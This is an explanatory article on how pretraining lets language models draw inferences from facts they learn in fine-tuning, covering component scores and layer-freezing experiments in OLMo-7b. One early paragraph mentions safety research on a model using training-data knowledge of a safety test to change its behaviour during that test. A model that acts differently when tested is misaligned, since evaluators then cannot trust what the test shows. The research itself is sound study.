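# Extractive structures: how pretraining lets language models draw inferences from facts learned in fine-tuning

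## What has to be explained when a model reasons from a fact it was fine-tuned on?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text (pretraining), and they or others can then train it a little further on a small set of sentences (fine-tuning). Suppose the fine-tuning set includes "John Doe lives in Tokyo". If someone then asks the model what language the people in John Doe's city speak, it will often answer "Japanese" without writing out any intermediate steps. It does so even though the question does not mention Tokyo and no training sentence connects John Doe, an invented person, with Japanese.

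Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning (OCR). A model does it when it correctly answers a question about an implication of a fact it was trained on, although the prompt contains neither the fact nor the implication and the model never trained on the implication. The implication follows from the new fact together with something the model already knows, which in this case is that people in Tokyo speak Japanese.

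The term "out-of-context reasoning" comes from AI safety research. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) first defined it, borrowing "out-of-context" from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Berglund and colleagues worried that a model undergoing a safety test might draw on papers about that test in its training data. In their simplified version, one training document states that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot, and another states that Pangolin answers in German. The test is whether the model replies in German to a question about the weather when the prompt mentions only Latent AI. Their models failed with ordinary fine-tuning but had partial success on this two-document task when the training set included many paraphrases of each description.

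Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, now defines the term more broadly to include any conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, as long as that reasoning does not appear in the model's context. For example, it would count if a model immediately named the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born. Evans concedes that we often can't be sure the model hasn't memorized the answer to such a question. Fine-tuning on invented facts mostly removes that doubt, because the experimenter knows when the model was trained on the fact and that it was not trained on the implication.

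In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) investigate which parts of a model let it reason from a fine-tuned fact and how those parts arise. They propose that some parts store the new fact, earlier parts query it, and later parts turn it into the answer. They call the querying and answering parts "extractive structures" and propose that the model learns them during pretraining.

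### The parts of a model

A model's weights are its stored numbers. OLMo-7b, the open model from the Allen Institute for AI that Feng and colleagues used for their main experiments, has about seven billion of them. The weights change during training but not when the model answers a question. To produce an answer, the model computes a second set of numbers, the activations, which depend on both the weights and the prompt and are discarded afterwards.

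Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. At each position, a vector (a list of numbers) passes through a stack of layers (32 in OLMo-7b). Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at a single position. Many researchers have thought that MLPs store facts, since an MLP can map one pattern ("John Doe") to another ("Tokyo"). The attention heads and the MLP add their outputs to the vector, so later layers receive the earlier results along with the original input. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token.

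Given the prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", the model has to produce its answer at "speak", a few positions after the name. Any information it retrieves about John Doe at the name must reach "speak", and the model must work out the language by the last layer, because later layers can't pass results back to earlier ones.

This computation from prompt to prediction is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes what small change to each weight would make the correct next token more probable. An optimizer then applies the changes. Feng and colleagues use "component" to mean one MLP or one attention head at one layer and one token position. The MLP of layer 10 therefore counts as one component at "John" and another at "Doe", although its weights are the same at both positions and only its input differs.

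### Fine-tuning as a message

Feng and colleagues describe out-of-context reasoning (OCR) as a communication problem. Fine-tuning is the sender, which encodes "John Doe lives in Tokyo" as a change to the weights. That weight change is the channel, and it is all that remains of the sentence after training. The receiver is the later forward pass, which must use the altered weights to answer "Japanese" to the question about language.

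This is puzzling because fine-tuning changes the weights without any information about the test question. The backward pass makes "Tokyo" more probable after "John Doe lives in", but many different weight changes would do that, and some would be useless for anything else. For example, a change in the last few layers could raise the probability of "Tokyo" only when the text so far is exactly "John Doe lives in". The model would then complete the training sentence perfectly. But the test question doesn't contain the phrase "lives in", and even if something did call up "Tokyo" that late, few layers would remain to convert a city into a language. Feng and colleagues produced this kind of failure by freezing some layers during fine-tuning, which gave them models that recall every fact but do badly on the implications.

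A little algebra shows what the receiver needs. Let a component multiply its input vector *z* by a weight matrix *W*, and let fine-tuning add the simplest possible change, Δ*W* = *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are fixed vectors. The output then shifts by

Δ*W z* = *u*(*v*ᵀ*z*).

The shift always points along *u*, and its size depends on how much the input overlaps with *v*. If there is no overlap, the output is the same as before fine-tuning. Real weight changes are more complicated, but Feng and colleagues note that they are often low-rank, meaning that a fairly small number of such terms makes up most of the change. So the question about John Doe's city has to produce an activation close enough to one that occurred during fine-tuning, and the layers above must then be able to make use of *u*.

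There is no obvious reason for either condition to hold. The training sentence and the test question share little besides a name, and nothing in the fine-tuning objective rewards storing the fact in a form that other questions can use. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, an earlier draft of the paper, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt ask whether it is "just a coincidence" that fine-tuning changes the weights in a way the rest of the model can exploit. They think it is not, and suggest that the encoding can be arbitrary as long as other parts of the model later learn to read it, and that this learning happens during pretraining.

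An explanation therefore has to identify which components store the fact and which ones read it. It also has to show how the components that read the fact developed, since they must already exist when fine-tuning begins and must work for facts about people the model has never encountered.

### Two sets of invented facts

Feng and colleagues study this with two-step inferences. The question mentions a head entity (John Doe), which leads to a bridge entity (Tokyo), which in turn leads to the answer, the tail entity (Japanese). The bridge appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model has to supply it internally.

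The new fact can supply either step, and each case has its own test set. In FIRST-HOP, the new fact links the head to the bridge, and the model already has the fact that links the bridge to the tail. In SECOND-HOP, the model already has the first link, and the new fact supplies the second.

| | FIRST-HOP | SECOND-HOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training fact | "[Name] lives in" → "[city]" | "The mayor of [city] is" → "[Name]" |
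| Test question | "The people in the city [Name] is from speak" → "[language]" | "The mayor of the city that contains [landmark] is" → "[Name]" |
| Head, bridge, tail | name, city, language | landmark, city, name |
| Step that is new | name to city | city to name |

Both sets use the same 20 invented names, such as Grace Miller and Ethan Parker, and the same 20 cities, paired at random. Each city is associated with a language and a landmark. Mumbai, for example, has Marathi and the Gateway of India, and Nairobi has Swahili and Uhuru Gardens. No two cities share a language. If Grace Miller is paired with Nairobi, the model can infer the answer "Swahili" only by using that new fact.

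Inventing both facts would give the experimenters even tighter control. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tried this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Their models recalled each fact perfectly but performed at chance when they had to combine two separately learned invented facts without writing out the steps. With one invented fact and one from pretraining, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached about 20% accuracy, which is modest, but it could answer the pretrained half of the question only about 65% of the time. Because models can sometimes combine the facts in this mixed design, it is the natural place to look for a mechanism.

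The two sets are still narrow. Every training fact links a person to a city, and Balesni and colleagues advise caution about the results for that reason. Their own mixed experiment used 17 kinds of fact, such as a person's favorite programming language. The wording is also a little loose, since FIRST-HOP uses "lives" in the training facts but "is from" in the test questions, and the two may not be the same place. This probably does no harm when the model only has to pick among 20 languages.

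### Measuring success by rank

Feng and colleagues measure performance by the mean rank of the correct answer, not by the share of questions the model gets right. For each question, they sort the 20 answers that occur in the test set by the probability the model assigns to each as a continuation of the prompt, from highest to lowest. The rank of the correct answer is its position in that list, counting from 0. Suppose Grace Miller lives in Tokyo, so the correct language is Japanese. If the model puts French first and Japanese second, the rank is 1. If the correct language comes first for Ethan Parker and sixth for Olivia Hughes, their ranks are 0 and 5, and the mean rank over the three people is (1 + 0 + 5)/3 = 2.

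A perfect mean rank is 0. A model that orders the 20 candidates at random is equally likely to put the right one at any rank from 0 to 19, so its expected mean rank is (0 + 1 + … + 19)/20 = 190/20 = 9.5.

A model cannot improve on this merely by preferring common languages. If it ignores the name and always ranks the 20 languages in the same order, with English first and Spanish second, its mean rank is again 9.5, because each language is the right answer for exactly one person and so each rank from 0 to 19 occurs once. To do better, a model has to connect particular people with particular languages.

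The measure is also lenient because the correct answer has to beat only the 19 other candidates. A model could score 0 while giving most of its probability to a word outside the list, so mean ranks are not comparable with the accuracy figures of Balesni and colleagues. An average can also hide a few bad failures among many successes, as it hides Olivia Hughes's rank of 5 in the example.

### Training on facts alone

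Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a checkpoint of OLMo-7b from just before the last phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to zero, so that fine-tuning would resemble learning new facts during pretraining. They went through the 20 facts eight times in batches of eight, for a total of about two dozen weight updates. They based the updates only on errors in the answer (the city in FIRST-HOP, the name in SECOND-HOP) and used the implications only for testing.

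| Mean rank | Facts, before | Facts, after | Implications, before | Implications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST-HOP | 9.20 | 0.00 | 9.25 | 0.00 |
| SECOND-HOP | 9.10 | 0.00 | 9.50 | 1.80 |

Before fine-tuning, the model performs close to chance on everything, as expected, because the pairings are random. Afterwards it ranks the right language first for all 20 people, though the fine-tuning data contained nothing about languages. It also improves a great deal on SECOND-HOP, but isn't perfect. Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b improve on both sets too at suitable learning rates, and they also do worse on SECOND-HOP than on the other set.

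When Feng and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, OLMo-7b still learned the facts, but its ranks on the implications were significantly worse. Two training runs can therefore teach a model a fact equally well but differ in how well they prepare it to use that fact. An explanation of OCR has to account for this difference as well as for whether the model learned the fact.

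Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a similar gap in a different kind of task. They class the Tokyo inference as entailment, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and study a looser kind of generalization. They gave models arbitrary labels for things the models already knew about, so that Paris might get "crab" because it is in Europe, and checked whether Munich would get "crab" too. Across 70 relations and eleven models, how easily a linear classifier could read the original facts from a model's activations predicted success better than how well the model recalled those facts.

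Models fail almost completely at some inferences. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that models trained by ordinary next-token prediction on "A > B" score near 0% when they have to get from B back to A. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, but a one-billion-parameter model still scored only about 50%.

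## What are informative, upstream and downstream components, and how is each detected?

Feng and colleagues distinguish three roles a component can play when a model answers a question about an implication of a fact it has learned. For example, a model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" might have to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak".

A component is informative if its weight change during fine-tuning stores the new fact in a form the rest of the model can use. Fine-tuning shifts every component's weights a little, but most of those shifts don't affect the answer. In this example, an informative component learns to turn a representation of "John Doe" into one of "Tokyo".

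An upstream component turns the prompt into the internal query that activates the stored fact. Here it builds the representation of "John Doe" that the informative component responds to. Fine-tuning doesn't have to change an upstream component, but the model can't use the stored fact without one.

A downstream component turns the retrieved fact into the answer. It converts "Tokyo" into "Japanese", or carries "Tokyo" to the position where another component converts it, much as it would if the prompt had mentioned Tokyo. Feng and colleagues define extractive structures as all three kinds of component working together, but they also use the term for only the upstream and downstream components, which they think form in pretraining.

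Nobody can read these roles directly from the model's seven billion weights, so Feng and colleagues define a score for each role using an intervention. They change one thing inside the model, leave the rest alone, and measure how much better or worse the model does on the question.

### The three scores

The reward *R* measures the model's performance as the log-probability of the first token of the correct answer. The first token is enough because no two answers in a test set begin with the same one. Unlike a rank, a log-probability changes smoothly as the weights change, which matters for the approximations below. But if fine-tuning made every language more probable at the end of the question, *R* would rise for "Japanese" even though the model had learned nothing about John Doe, while the mean rank would stay at chance.

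For a single component, let *z* be its input, *W* its weights, *y* = *f*(*z*, *W*) its output, and *L* the weights of all later components. Plain letters refer to the original model and primed letters (*z*′, *W*′, *L*′) to the fine-tuned one. *R*(*a* ← *b*) is the reward when the original model runs with *a* replaced by *b*. Each component belongs to one token position, so replacing its weights changes them only at that position.

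The informative score is

*I* = *R*(*W* ← *W*′) − *R*.

The experimenter gives one component its fine-tuned weights and keeps the original weights everywhere else. If the reward goes up, that component's weight change helps by itself.

The downstream score is

*D* = *R*(*y* ← *f*(*z*′, *W*)) − *R*.

Here the component keeps its old weights but receives the input *z*′ that the fine-tuned earlier layers produce. Its output then goes into the original model. Any gain must come from applying an ability the component already had to new information.

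A component's output in the fine-tuned model reflects both its new input and its own new weights, so copying that output, though simpler, wouldn't isolate the effect of the weights. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to activation patching, the common practice of replacing an activation with its value from another run. Patching can't show whether a component extracts new information or just passes along what earlier parts computed. They instead run the pretrained model with fine-tuned weights swapped in for chosen components at chosen token positions. This is the same intervention as in the informative score, but it is usually applied to many components at once.

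The upstream score requires two comparisons. Ablating a component means replacing its output with a fixed baseline value *ȳ*, and the component's importance is the reward the model loses as a result, *R* − *R*(*y* ← *ȳ*). Feng and colleagues compare this importance under the new and the old later weights:

*U* = (*R*(*L* ← *L*′) − *R*(*L* ← *L*′, *y* ← *ȳ*)) − (*R* − *R*(*y* ← *ȳ*)).

The subtraction removes components that affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the new fact. For example, a component might make "English" more likely after an English-sounding name. If ablating it changes the reward by the same amount before and after fine-tuning, *U* is zero. An upstream component matters more after fine-tuning, when the later layers contain something for it to activate.

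### A chain of three multiplications

A very small "model" shows how the scores separate the roles. It takes one number *x* and has three parts in a row:

*u* = 2*x*, *v* = *wu*, *R* = 3*v*.

Let *x* = 1, let fine-tuning change *w* from 0 to 1, and let the ablation baseline be 0. Before fine-tuning, *u* = 2, *v* = 0 and *R* = 0. Afterwards *u* is still 2, but *v* = 2 and *R* = 6.

Swapping the new *w* into the middle part raises *R* from 0 to 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, so the middle part's informative score is 6. Fine-tuning doesn't change the multipliers 2 and 3, so swapping them has no effect on *R*, and the first and last parts have informative scores of 0.

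For the downstream scores, each part keeps its old weight and gets its input from the fine-tuned model. The last part now receives 2 instead of 0 and outputs 3 × 2 = 6, so it scores a gain of 6. The middle and first parts score 0 because their inputs, *u* = 2 and *x*, are the same in both models.

Under the new *w*, ablating *u* cuts the reward from 6 to 0, so the first part's importance is 6. Under the old *w*, the reward is 0 with or without *u*, so its importance is 0. Its upstream score is therefore 6 − 0 = 6. The only weight after the middle part is the 3, which did not change, so the middle part's two importances are equal and its upstream score is 0. The last part has no later weights, so it also scores 0.

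| Part | Upstream | Informative | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (*u* = 2*x*) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle (*v* = *wu*) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Last (*R* = 3*v*) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The scores in the table add up to 18, although the reward rose by only 6. Each of the three parts scores the full 6 because the chain fails without it. A fourth part that passed the result along unchanged would also score 6. The scores are therefore not shares of the improvement, and many high scores in one region of a real model could come from a long chain of necessary steps.

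### Gradients in place of interventions

Computing the exact scores in a large model takes many runs. OLMo-7b has 32 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 320 MLP components, and each one needs its own forward pass to compute its exact informative score. The attention heads add many more, and all of these passes must be repeated for every question. Dividing the model more finely requires far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons when a 70-billion-parameter model processes a 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted separately at each position.

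Feng and colleagues avoid these runs with a linear approximation. For any quantity *q* inside the model,

*R*(*q* ← *q*₁) − *R*(*q* ← *q*₂) ≈ (∂*R*/∂*q*)(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

The gradient ∂*R*/∂*q* is the rate at which the reward changes as *q* changes, so multiplying it by the size of the change gives an estimate of the effect. One backward pass computes the gradients for every component at once. The scores become

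*I* ≈ (∂*R*/∂*W*)(*W*′ − *W*),

*D* ≈ (∂*R*/∂*y*)(*f*(*z*′, *W*) − *y*),

*U* ≈ (*g*ₗ − *g*)(*y* − *ȳ*),

where *g* is ∂*R*/∂*y* in the original model and *g*ₗ is the same gradient after the later weights, and only those, have changed to *L*′.

In the toy chain these estimates are exact. For the middle part, the gradient of *R* with respect to *w* is 3*u* = 6, and *w* changes by 1, so the estimate is 6. For the first part, the gradient of *R* with respect to *u* is 3*w*, which goes from 0 to 3, and *u* is 2 above its baseline, so the upstream estimate is also 6.

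Computing the informative scores for all components takes one forward and one backward pass on the original weights. Computing the downstream scores takes one backward pass and three forward passes: one on the original weights, one on the new weights to get every *z*′, and roughly one more to run each *z*′ through its component's original weights.

The upstream score doesn't get the same saving. Its gradient *g*ₗ belongs to a hybrid model, with original weights up to and including the component and fine-tuned weights after it. The point where old weights give way to new ones differs from component to component, so the later layers have to run again each time. Feng and colleagues substitute *g*′, the gradient in the fully fine-tuned model, which one forward and one backward pass supply for every component:

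*Ũ* = (*g*′ − *g*)(*y* − *ȳ*).

The substitute reflects more than changes in the later weights, because the component's input and output also change in the fully fine-tuned model, and either change can alter how later layers respond to it. Suppose another part sits after *w* and always outputs *k* = 3, and the reward is now *R* = *kv*. No weight after this part changes, so its true upstream score is 0. But the gradient of *R* with respect to *k* is *v*, which fine-tuning raises from 0 to 2, so *Ũ* = (2 − 0)(3 − 0) = 6. The substitute can therefore give a high upstream score to a component that comes after the stored fact and did not help retrieve it.

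### How a component's importance can grow

There is a better reason to accept the substitute than its low cost. With *g* as the gradient in the original model, the importance of a component is approximately

*g* · (*f*(*z*, *W*) − *ȳ*).

Now let fine-tuning change all the weights by a small amount, and write δ for the resulting small change in each quantity. With *ȳ* held fixed, the product rule gives three terms for the change in importance:

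δ*g* · (*f*(*z*, *W*) − *ȳ*) + *g* · (∂*f*/∂*W*) δ*W* + *g* · (∂*f*/∂*z*) δ*z*.

The first term is the change in gradient times the distance from the baseline, which is *Ũ*. In the second, the chain rule makes *g* · (∂*f*/∂*W*) equal to ∂*R*/∂*W*, and multiplying by the weight change gives the linearized *I*. In the third, (∂*f*/∂*z*) δ*z* is the first-order change in output when the component keeps its old weights and gets a new input, so the term is the linearized *D*. To first order, then,

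change in importance = *Ũ* + *I* + *D*.

To this order, a component can become more important only because later layers respond to it differently, its own weights have changed, or its input has changed. In the toy chain, the importance of every part rises from 0 to 6, each because of a different term. Feng and colleagues conclude that the three scores should be comparable in size, which would not be obvious from their separate definitions. The sum is exact only for *Ũ*. The original *U* has two further terms, for the effects of the component's changed input and output on later processing.

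### The link with influence functions

Feng and colleagues note that their linearized informative score is related to influence functions, a method from statistics for estimating how a model would change if one more example were added to its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. If *h* is some measurable output of the model, ℓ the loss on the extra example and **H** the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the influence of the example on *h* is

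−(∇*h*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

The factor −**H**⁻¹∇ℓ predicts how the example would move the weights, and ∇*h* converts that movement into a change in output. The informative score has the same form, with *R* in place of *h*, but uses the actual weight change from fine-tuning. It also covers only one component at a time, though influence functions can be split up in much the same way. Grosse and colleagues divided influence by layer and found it spread about evenly on average, though the influence behind more abstract kinds of generalization was concentrated in the middle layers.

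The comparison also helps explain why training on a fact should help with a different question. Suppose fine-tuning were one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The weight change would be η times the gradient of the log-probability of "Tokyo" in the training sentence. A component's informative score would then be η times the dot product of two gradients, one for the training sentence and one for the test question. The component is informative if the change that helps with "lives in" also helps with "speak". Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses a more elaborate optimizer, so this is a simplification.

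The informative score partly avoids a known weakness of influence functions. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions match the results of actual retraining poorly and probably miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. The informative score uses the real weight change, so it doesn't need to predict how training will change the weights, but it still estimates an effect from a gradient.

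### How accurate are the linear estimates?

A linear estimate can easily put a log-probability above 0, its maximum. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model's raw score for the correct one starts 3 points below the other. The log-probability of the correct answer is then about −3.05. If a change moves its raw score to 3 points above the other, the log-probability rises by 3, to about −0.05. But the gradient at the start is about 0.95, and multiplying it by the 6-point change gives an estimated rise of 5.7, which would make the answer's probability greater than 1.

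Researchers have found errors of this size in real models when using gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found only a weak correlation (*R*² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. The method can also underestimate effects. Kramár and colleagues found that it misses important components when an attention head starts out in a flat region, where small changes have almost no effect but the actual change has a large one. It also misses components whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, because a small error in either one can then bring the estimated total close to zero.

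*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most relevant figures, since it uses the same reward, the log-probability of the correct next token, and includes factual prompts. On those prompts, the error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 42% and 69% of the range of true effects across five models. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, and relatively little from the component itself. Adding a second-order term almost eliminated the error on some other tasks, but on factual prompts even the paper's multi-step version left an error of between 32% and 64%.

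These studies replaced activations with values from a different prompt, whereas Feng and colleagues compare two sets of weights a couple of dozen small updates apart. The errors in this comparison may therefore be smaller, but I would not count on it, because those updates were enough to move the correct language from a chance-level rank to first. The upstream score also involves an ablation, which needn't be a small change.

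Large errors in the estimated size of effects don't necessarily ruin their ranking. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found an error of 52% but a rank correlation of 0.72 between estimated and true effects. The scores are therefore more useful for finding which components to examine than for measuring how much each contributes. Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradient estimates this way, as a first screen before exact interventions on the top candidates. Feng and colleagues also follow their scores with an exact intervention, but on whole blocks of layers rather than individual components.

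### What the scores leave out

The baseline *ȳ* causes one limit that would remain even if the arithmetic were exact. Feng and colleagues set it to the component's average output across the dataset. All the questions in a test set use the same template, so a component that encodes only "this question is about a language" produces nearly the same output every time. That output is close to the average, so the component's upstream score is close to zero even if the model could not answer without it. The upstream score therefore mostly detects components whose output varies from one person or landmark to another.

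To average outputs across prompts, the experimenters also have to align the token positions, so they treat every entity as two tokens long and drop the activations at all but the last two tokens of longer ones. This matters little for a name like Grace Miller, but the head entities in SECOND-HOP are landmarks, and in "Ho Chi Minh Mausoleum" the words that indicate Vietnam probably fall outside the last two tokens. The results omit any component that acts at those earlier positions.

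Another problem with ablation is that the rest of the model reacts to it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including OLMo, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is larger. Ablating a layer therefore gives the next layer less to reverse, so the net loss is smaller than what the ablated layer would have added. An ablation score measures this net loss, so even an accurate score can be a poor guide to what the component was computing.

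The informative score also tests one component at a time, so it can miss components when a fact depends on several. Suppose the toy chain had two weights in the middle, *R* = 3 × *w*₂ × *w*₁ × 2, and fine-tuning changed both from 0 to 1. Changing both raises the reward to 6, but changing only one leaves it at 0, so both informative scores are 0. Nief and colleagues found a milder version of this in models fine-tuned on invented facts about film casts. Swapping in the new weights at both the first actor's name and the final token nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. In some cases one of the two positions was enough, but others needed both.

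A component's role depends on which training run and which question the experimenter chooses. In the original toy chain, the multipliers end up as 2, 1 and 3. Another model could start with 2, 1 and 0 and reach the same final values by learning the 3. Its last part would then be informative and its middle part upstream, even though the two finished models would be identical. Because the scores describe a change between two sets of weights, Feng and colleagues can also apply them to a weight graft. Similarly, a component that turns "Tokyo" into "Japanese" is downstream when the question is about John Doe's language, but is not useful when the question is where he lives.

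## Where do these components sit in a real model, and what happens when layers are frozen?

If a model answers a two-step question by recalling one fact and then another, some of its components must get from the head entity to the bridge, and others from the bridge to the tail. Yang and colleagues argued in 2024 that pretrained models work this way. Feng and colleagues therefore predict that their three scores will show the same components handling each step in both test sets, but in different roles, because fine-tuning supplies a different step in each set.

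In FIRST-HOP, the components that map John Doe to Tokyo should be informative, and those that map Tokyo to Japanese should be downstream. In SECOND-HOP, the components that map the Senso-ji Temple to Tokyo should be upstream, and those that map Tokyo to its mayor should be informative.

### The scores in OLMo-7b

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7b models on each set of facts for eight epochs (passes through the data). They kept the embedding layers, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities, fixed. They then used these models to compute the scores on the implications and averaged the scores over each dataset.

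| Where the scores are high | Role in FIRST-HOP | Role in SECOND-HOP |
|---|---|---|
| Early and middle MLPs, at the head entity | Informative | Upstream |
| Late MLPs, at the last token | Downstream | Informative |
| Late attention heads, at the last token | Downstream, and partly informative | Partly informative |

As predicted, early and middle MLPs add information about Tokyo to the representation of "John Doe", and attention then brings that information to "speak", where late MLPs map it to a language. The paper's text places these last-token MLPs in the late layers, but the caption under the plotted scores places them in the early-middle layers. The text is probably right, because the freezing experiment below also points to the late layers.

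Two of the results differ from earlier work on how pretrained models recall facts. First, the late attention heads store part of the new fact, whereas earlier studies tended to treat attention as moving facts around and MLPs as storing them. Second, both tokens of a name hold information about the city, whereas earlier studies had found this mainly at the last token. The dataset may partly explain the second result. A component at "Grace" can't yet take "Miller" into account, but the 20 people all have different first names, so "Grace" is enough to identify her.

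### Freezing layers during fine-tuning

The scores are estimates from gradients, so Feng and colleagues tested them with a direct intervention. They repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, meaning that those layers kept their pretrained weights while the others trained as usual. In one run they froze the first 24 of the 32 layers, and in another the last 8. These are the mean ranks, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 9.5:

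| Layers frozen during training | FIRST-HOP facts | FIRST-HOP implications | SECOND-HOP facts | SECOND-HOP implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learns the training facts perfectly whichever block is frozen, but what it can infer from them depends on the block. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still ranks Tokyo first after "John Doe lives in", but it does badly when asked what language people in his city speak. It has stored the fact in the last eight layers, too late for the model to turn a city into a language.

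Freezing the last eight layers causes the opposite problem. The model can name the mayor when the prompt contains the word "Tokyo", because its early layers can look up the new fact at that word. If the prompt mentions the Senso-ji Temple instead, those layers first have to work out that the temple is in Tokyo. Later layers would then have to supply the mayor's name, but they didn't learn it because they were frozen.

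Both failures are partial, since 6.50 and 6.60 are better than chance. This may be because the boundary at layer 24 is approximate, and a little of each kind of recall happens on the other side of it. The test gives little information about exact depth because it divides the model into only two blocks. It also can't separate MLPs from attention heads, or distinguish between token positions, because freezing a layer fixes all its weights at every position.

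Small differences in the table don't mean much. Every value is a multiple of 0.05, which is what a single run on 20 questions would produce, so the 0.10 for FIRST-HOP with late layers frozen amounts to two places in total across 20 people. But a rise from 0.00 to 6.50 amounts to 130 places, far too many to come from one or two unlucky answers.

### Resetting layers after fine-tuning

In a variant of the experiment, Feng and colleagues trained all the layers and only afterwards restored the pretrained weights in one of the two blocks:

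| Layers reset after training | FIRST-HOP facts | FIRST-HOP implications | SECOND-HOP facts | SECOND-HOP implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

Freezing layers shows where a model can store a fact if training leaves it no other place, while resetting them shows where ordinary fine-tuning actually stored it. The last eight layers can learn the FIRST-HOP facts perfectly when only they are trained. But when all the layers train together, the changes in those eight layers are not enough to recall the facts, and the mean rank rises to 5.10 once the early changes are removed. Removing the late changes barely affects recall of the facts in either set.

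Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stores facts across all the layers, but disproportionately in the early and middle ones. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because their early block contains three quarters of the layers and would hold most of the change even if fine-tuning spread it evenly. Resetting some layers also disrupts the others, because they were trained together. The late layers adapted to the output of the altered early layers, so they may store something useful that stops working when the early weights are reset.

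Freezing the first 24 layers *improves* the SECOND-HOP rank from 1.80 to 0.50, an odd result in the freezing table that Feng and colleagues don't discuss. The two experiments together help to explain it. Removing the early-layer changes after training leaves the rank almost unchanged at 1.85, so those changes probably don't interfere with the inference.

A better explanation is that the early layers do work that the late layers would otherwise have to learn. Training changes the weights only while the model's answers are wrong or uncertain. Once the early layers have made the right name probable after "The mayor of Tokyo is", there is little error left for the late layers to correct. If the early layers can't change, the late layers must learn the whole fact, and the model needs it there to answer a SECOND-HOP question. The reset results fit this explanation, since the late changes from ordinary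 training recall the SECOND-HOP facts well but not perfectly (0.95). *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more extreme case in models trained from scratch, whose upper layers don't learn to look up the second fact at all from training on single facts.

This explanation still needs a direct test. The improvement from 1.80 to 0.50 is 26 places in total over 20 questions, so two very bad answers could account for all of it.

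### Learning rates and other models

Feng and colleagues tried four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, with between 4 and 16 epochs and five random seeds for each combination. OCR was sensitive to the learning rate, so they ran their main analysis at rates where it occurs most reliably, which means the localization results describe successful fine-tuning. The paper doesn't include the same scores for a run at 10⁻⁵, where OLMo-7b learned the facts but did worse on their implications. Those scores could show whether the higher rate stores the facts in less useful layers or damages the layers that read them.

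Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b show OCR only with a learning rate chosen for each model. Feng and colleagues describe the effects in these models as weaker and more sensitive to the training settings than in OLMo-7b, and say they don't know why. They report no localization or freezing results for these three models, so their evidence about layers comes only from OLMo-7b.

Research on knowledge editing provides some evidence for other models. Editing methods change a particular fact by altering a few weights directly, and many of them alter only early MLPs. That makes them comparable to fine-tuning with the late layers frozen, so a model should be able to use an edited fact as the first step of an inference but not as the second. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found exactly this in GPT-J, a model with six billion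 parameters. After edits to its early MLPs, it answered 64.29% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact came first, but only 2.93% when it came second. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same split with a newer editing method, AlphaEdit, in three more recent models:

| Accuracy after AlphaEdit | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step |
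|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 12% |

Zhang and colleagues also examined how an unedited GPT-J handles such questions. At the last token, information about the bridge was strongest around layers 15 to 17 of 28, and information about the answer was strongest later, around layers 21 to 24. When they weakened the bridge information in the middle layers, the correct answer became less probable. OLMo-7b seems to work in the same order, with the bridge before the answer.

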